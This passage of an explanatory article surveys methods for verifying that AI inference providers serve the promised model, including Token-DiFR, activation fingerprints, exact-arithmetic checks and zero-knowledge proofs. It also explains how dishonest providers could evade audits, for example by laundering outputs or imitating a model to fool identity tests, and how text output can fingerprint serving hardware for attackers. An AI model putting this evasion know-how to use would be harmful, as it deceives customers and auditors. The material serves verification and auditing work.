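The company took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Checking individual tokens against a reference would expose isolated mistakes even when Claude recovers from them.

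### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that a provider ran the model it promised. The method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), fixes the random draws, so the provider's tokens can differ from the verifier's only if the logits differ.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed.
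2. The provider generates an answer as usual and returns the text.
3. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer. Because it already has every token, it can process them in parallel.
4. At each position, the verifier recreates the Gumbel noise g from the seed and computes a score for every token, zᵢ + T·gᵢ. This is the sampling score described earlier multiplied by the temperature T, which leaves the ranking unchanged.
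5. It subtracts the claimed token's score from the highest score:

gap = max over i of (zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (z_claimed + T·g_claimed)

6. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few outliers cannot dominate the average. It assigns the maximum gap to any claimed token that its own top-k or top-p filter would have excluded.

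Suppose three tokens have scores of 5.30, 5.28 and 3.10. If the provider claims the first, the gap is zero. If it claims the second, the gap is 0.02, which could easily come from a single BF16 rounding step of 0.125, as in the earlier example of "know" and "have". If it claims the third, the gap is 2.20, or nearly 18 such steps.

A single large gap between the scores of the provider's token and the verifier's is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the provider ran a different model. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.93. A likely reason is the top-p filter. A rounding error can push a token just outside the provider's permitted set but leave it inside the verifier's, and the two may then pick tokens with very different scores. With 4-bit weights, gaps above 2.20 were more than ten times as common as in the honest runs, so the evidence builds up over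 many tokens.

The verifier sets the threshold by running the agreed configuration on trusted hardware. If 1% of batches from that configuration exceed the threshold, an honest provider will fail one check in a hundred on average, so a single failure is a reason to check again.

### What it detects, and how mixed hardware interferes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The baseline is a set of honest runs from several hardware set-ups. The 8-bit cache is a compressed version of the stored attention data.

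| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The AUROC for detecting 4-bit weights exceeds 0.999 at 300 tokens. A verifier who tolerates at most 1% false alarms needs more tokens, because the AUROC within that range was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 only at 1,000.

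The check requires this many tokens because even a wrong configuration usually produces the right token. The researchers report that over 98% of tokens match for honest providers, but their detailed results include exceptions.

| Provider's set-up | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software as the verifier | 99% | 99.9% |
| Four GPUs instead of one | 99% | 98% |
| Older GPU type (A100) | 99% | 97% |
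| Different software (HuggingFace) | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 99% |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a provider sampling at the wrong temperature matches the verifier more often than an honest provider using older GPUs. A threshold loose enough to accept the older GPUs will therefore accept the wrong temperature. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the wrong temperature.

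The HuggingFace runs matched less often than runs with an 8-bit cache, so the researchers left them out of the main baseline. A customer has to decide whether a difference of that size is acceptable, whatever its cause.

The change of hardware hardly affected the two models without experts. Near ties in the router could explain why the models with experts were affected more, but Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the architecture or the current software is responsible. Recording which experts each side selected would help settle this by showing whether the large gaps occur when the two sides select different experts.

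How the verifier combines the gaps also matters. In one simulated bug, the software ignored the probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the top two. The average gap did not reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B with the mixed baseline, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

### Fingerprints of the activations

Small errors in a provider's computation can leave the output tokens unchanged, so comparing tokens can miss them. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares hidden activations instead. These have thousands of numbers per token, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed, and sends only the result, often 2 to 32 numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results, which roughly reflects the distance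 between the full activations.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. The method needs no shared sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its software and send extra data. It matched the accuracy of TOPLOC, an earlier method that sends the largest activations, with 25–75% less data.

A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the right model over the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then pass it through the promised one to collect genuine fingerprints. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls this laundering.

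Laundering could still save a provider money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that the second pass cancels the savings. They themselves note that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. If the second pass costs a quarter as much as honest generation and the cheap model costs a tenth, laundering costs 35% as much as honest generation. Token-DiFR would catch laundering, since the cheap model's tokens would often differ from those the seed requires.

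### Tests without a shared seed

Many providers don't let customers set a seed. The simplest alternative to Token-DiFR is then cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier's model gives to the claimed tokens. Detecting some faults, including quantisation, takes roughly five to ten times as many samples with cross-entropy as with Token-DiFR.

A provider can also easily evade a cross-entropy check by lowering the temperature. For Qwen3-8B, cross-entropy averaged 0.38 in honest runs and 0.40 with 4-bit weights. Lowering the quantised model's temperature to 0.89 reduced its cross-entropy to 0.37, while the average Token-DiFR gap rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change reduced detection by cross-entropy almost to chance.

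Other tests compare whole distributions of answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues needs about 100 reference answers per prompt and could not reliably detect 8-bit quantisation. Newer tests use far less text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the log-probabilities of a single token over time, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, return log-probabilities.

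*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied, because at low temperature a small change to the model affects their output most. If two tokens are exactly tied and a change to the model moves their logits apart by 0.1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 73% at a temperature of 0.1, but only to 52.5% at a temperature of 1. The method detects subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. But a harmless change of GPU can also tip a near tie, so a detected change doesn't show that the provider cheated.

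A provider can prepare for such tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes providers that substitute a model without looking at the traffic, those that recognise known test prompts and send them to the real model, and those that imitate the real model's answer distributions. Its test, which uses everyday questions freshly worded for each audit, is meant to catch the first two. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a provider of the third kind, which fine-tunes a weak model to pass statistical identity tests. Imitation is much harder under Token-DiFR, because the weak model would have to reproduce the real one's choice at almost every token.

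### Audits of real providers

Token-DiFR works without a seed at temperature 0 because the model doesn't draw tokens at random. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used it this way to audit five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the unquantised model. SiliconFlow advertised that it used 8-bit weights, and its results resembled those of an 8-bit model.

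Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. As with Kimi K2, a poor match did not necessarily mean the provider was running a degraded model.

A provider could evade these audits by running the promised model only for requests at temperature 0. To check ordinary traffic, customers would need to set seeds and know the sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues therefore want providers to adopt a common sampling procedure, and have published an integration with vLLM.

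Moonshot's verifier now tests for specific faults. Its six checks include image input, tool calls and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so that they can fix their systems before release.

### Exact checks and closed models

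In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tries to remove the tolerance for rounding errors. The method is intended for an agreement between rival countries to limit AI development, where even small unexplained differences could conceal secret messages or extra computation.

Cankaya found that ordinary serving software gives bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format, number of GPUs and batch size are the same, regardless of what the other requests contain. The one true exception was a routine for certain quantised models that used atomic adds. These results support Thinking Machines Lab's account of why outputs vary.

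Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a server is running. If the provider logged that one number for each forward pass, verification would become a pass-or-fail test. The verifier would not need the same GPUs, because Cankaya's emulator reproduced the results of several Nvidia GPU models bit for bit on an ordinary processor.

An exact match doesn't rule out all cheating. Batch sizes of 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the results when the server processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. In such cases, a provider could add an unreported request to the batch and still produce a match.

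*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) gets identical results on different hardware by replacing floating-point numbers with integers. The verifier still has to repeat the computation, so checking everything would cancel the benefit of paying someone else to run the model. Random checks are cheaper. If a provider cheats on a fraction f of requests and each check is conclusive, n checks catch it with probability

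1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing system, assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. At 10%, 44 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one case, but the chance falls to 36% if the provider cheats on only 1% of requests.

Repeating the computation also requires the weights, which customers of a closed model do not have. *IMMACULATE* keeps the weights private with verifiable computation, in which the server proves that it calculated correctly. Song uses zero-knowledge proofs, as did the audit for hidden discrimination described earlier, and adapts them to floating-point arithmetic. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and settings. It then serves requests normally, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct. Each piece starts from its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors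 do not accumulate from one piece to the next.

At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass the check. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating a proof at the default settings took 450 seconds on a GPU. Checking a finished proof takes about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version of the proof reveals nothing about the model.

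### What rounding errors reveal about a server

Fu and colleagues warned that an attacker might also use the differences that complicate verification to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) showed that text alone can reveal the hardware and software.

They ran three small models on 30 combinations of serving program, attention software and GPU type. Their prompts included yes-or-no questions for which a model gives the two answers similar probabilities. Asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5-7B gave "yes" a probability of 38% on one system, 50% on another and 56% on a third. Other prompts asked for a rare string of characters, a number hidden in a long text, or a sentence repeated 100 times. They then trained a classifier to identify each system from its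 pattern of answers.

| Component | Chance | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

The task behind the perfect scores at temperature 0 was easy, because the classifier only had to recognise answers it had already seen from the same system. With a batch size absent from the training data, it identified the GPU type in 68% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. At higher temperatures, accuracy fell sharply if the attacker had trained the classifier at the wrong temperature.

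An attacker who knows which program serves a model can look for that program's known security flaws. Researchers have recently disclosed critical flaws in both vLLM and SGLang. A customer could use the same method to check that a provider uses the GPUs it advertises. Either would need a copy of each candidate system to collect training data, so the method wouldn't work on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

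Batch-invariant routines would hide the batch size but not the hardware, because different GPUs and programs would still add numbers in different orders. Adding noise to the model would mask the differences, but it would also change some answers. Wimbauer and colleagues consider limits on the number and length of prompts the easiest defence, though an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. The researchers did not try to infer a server's load.
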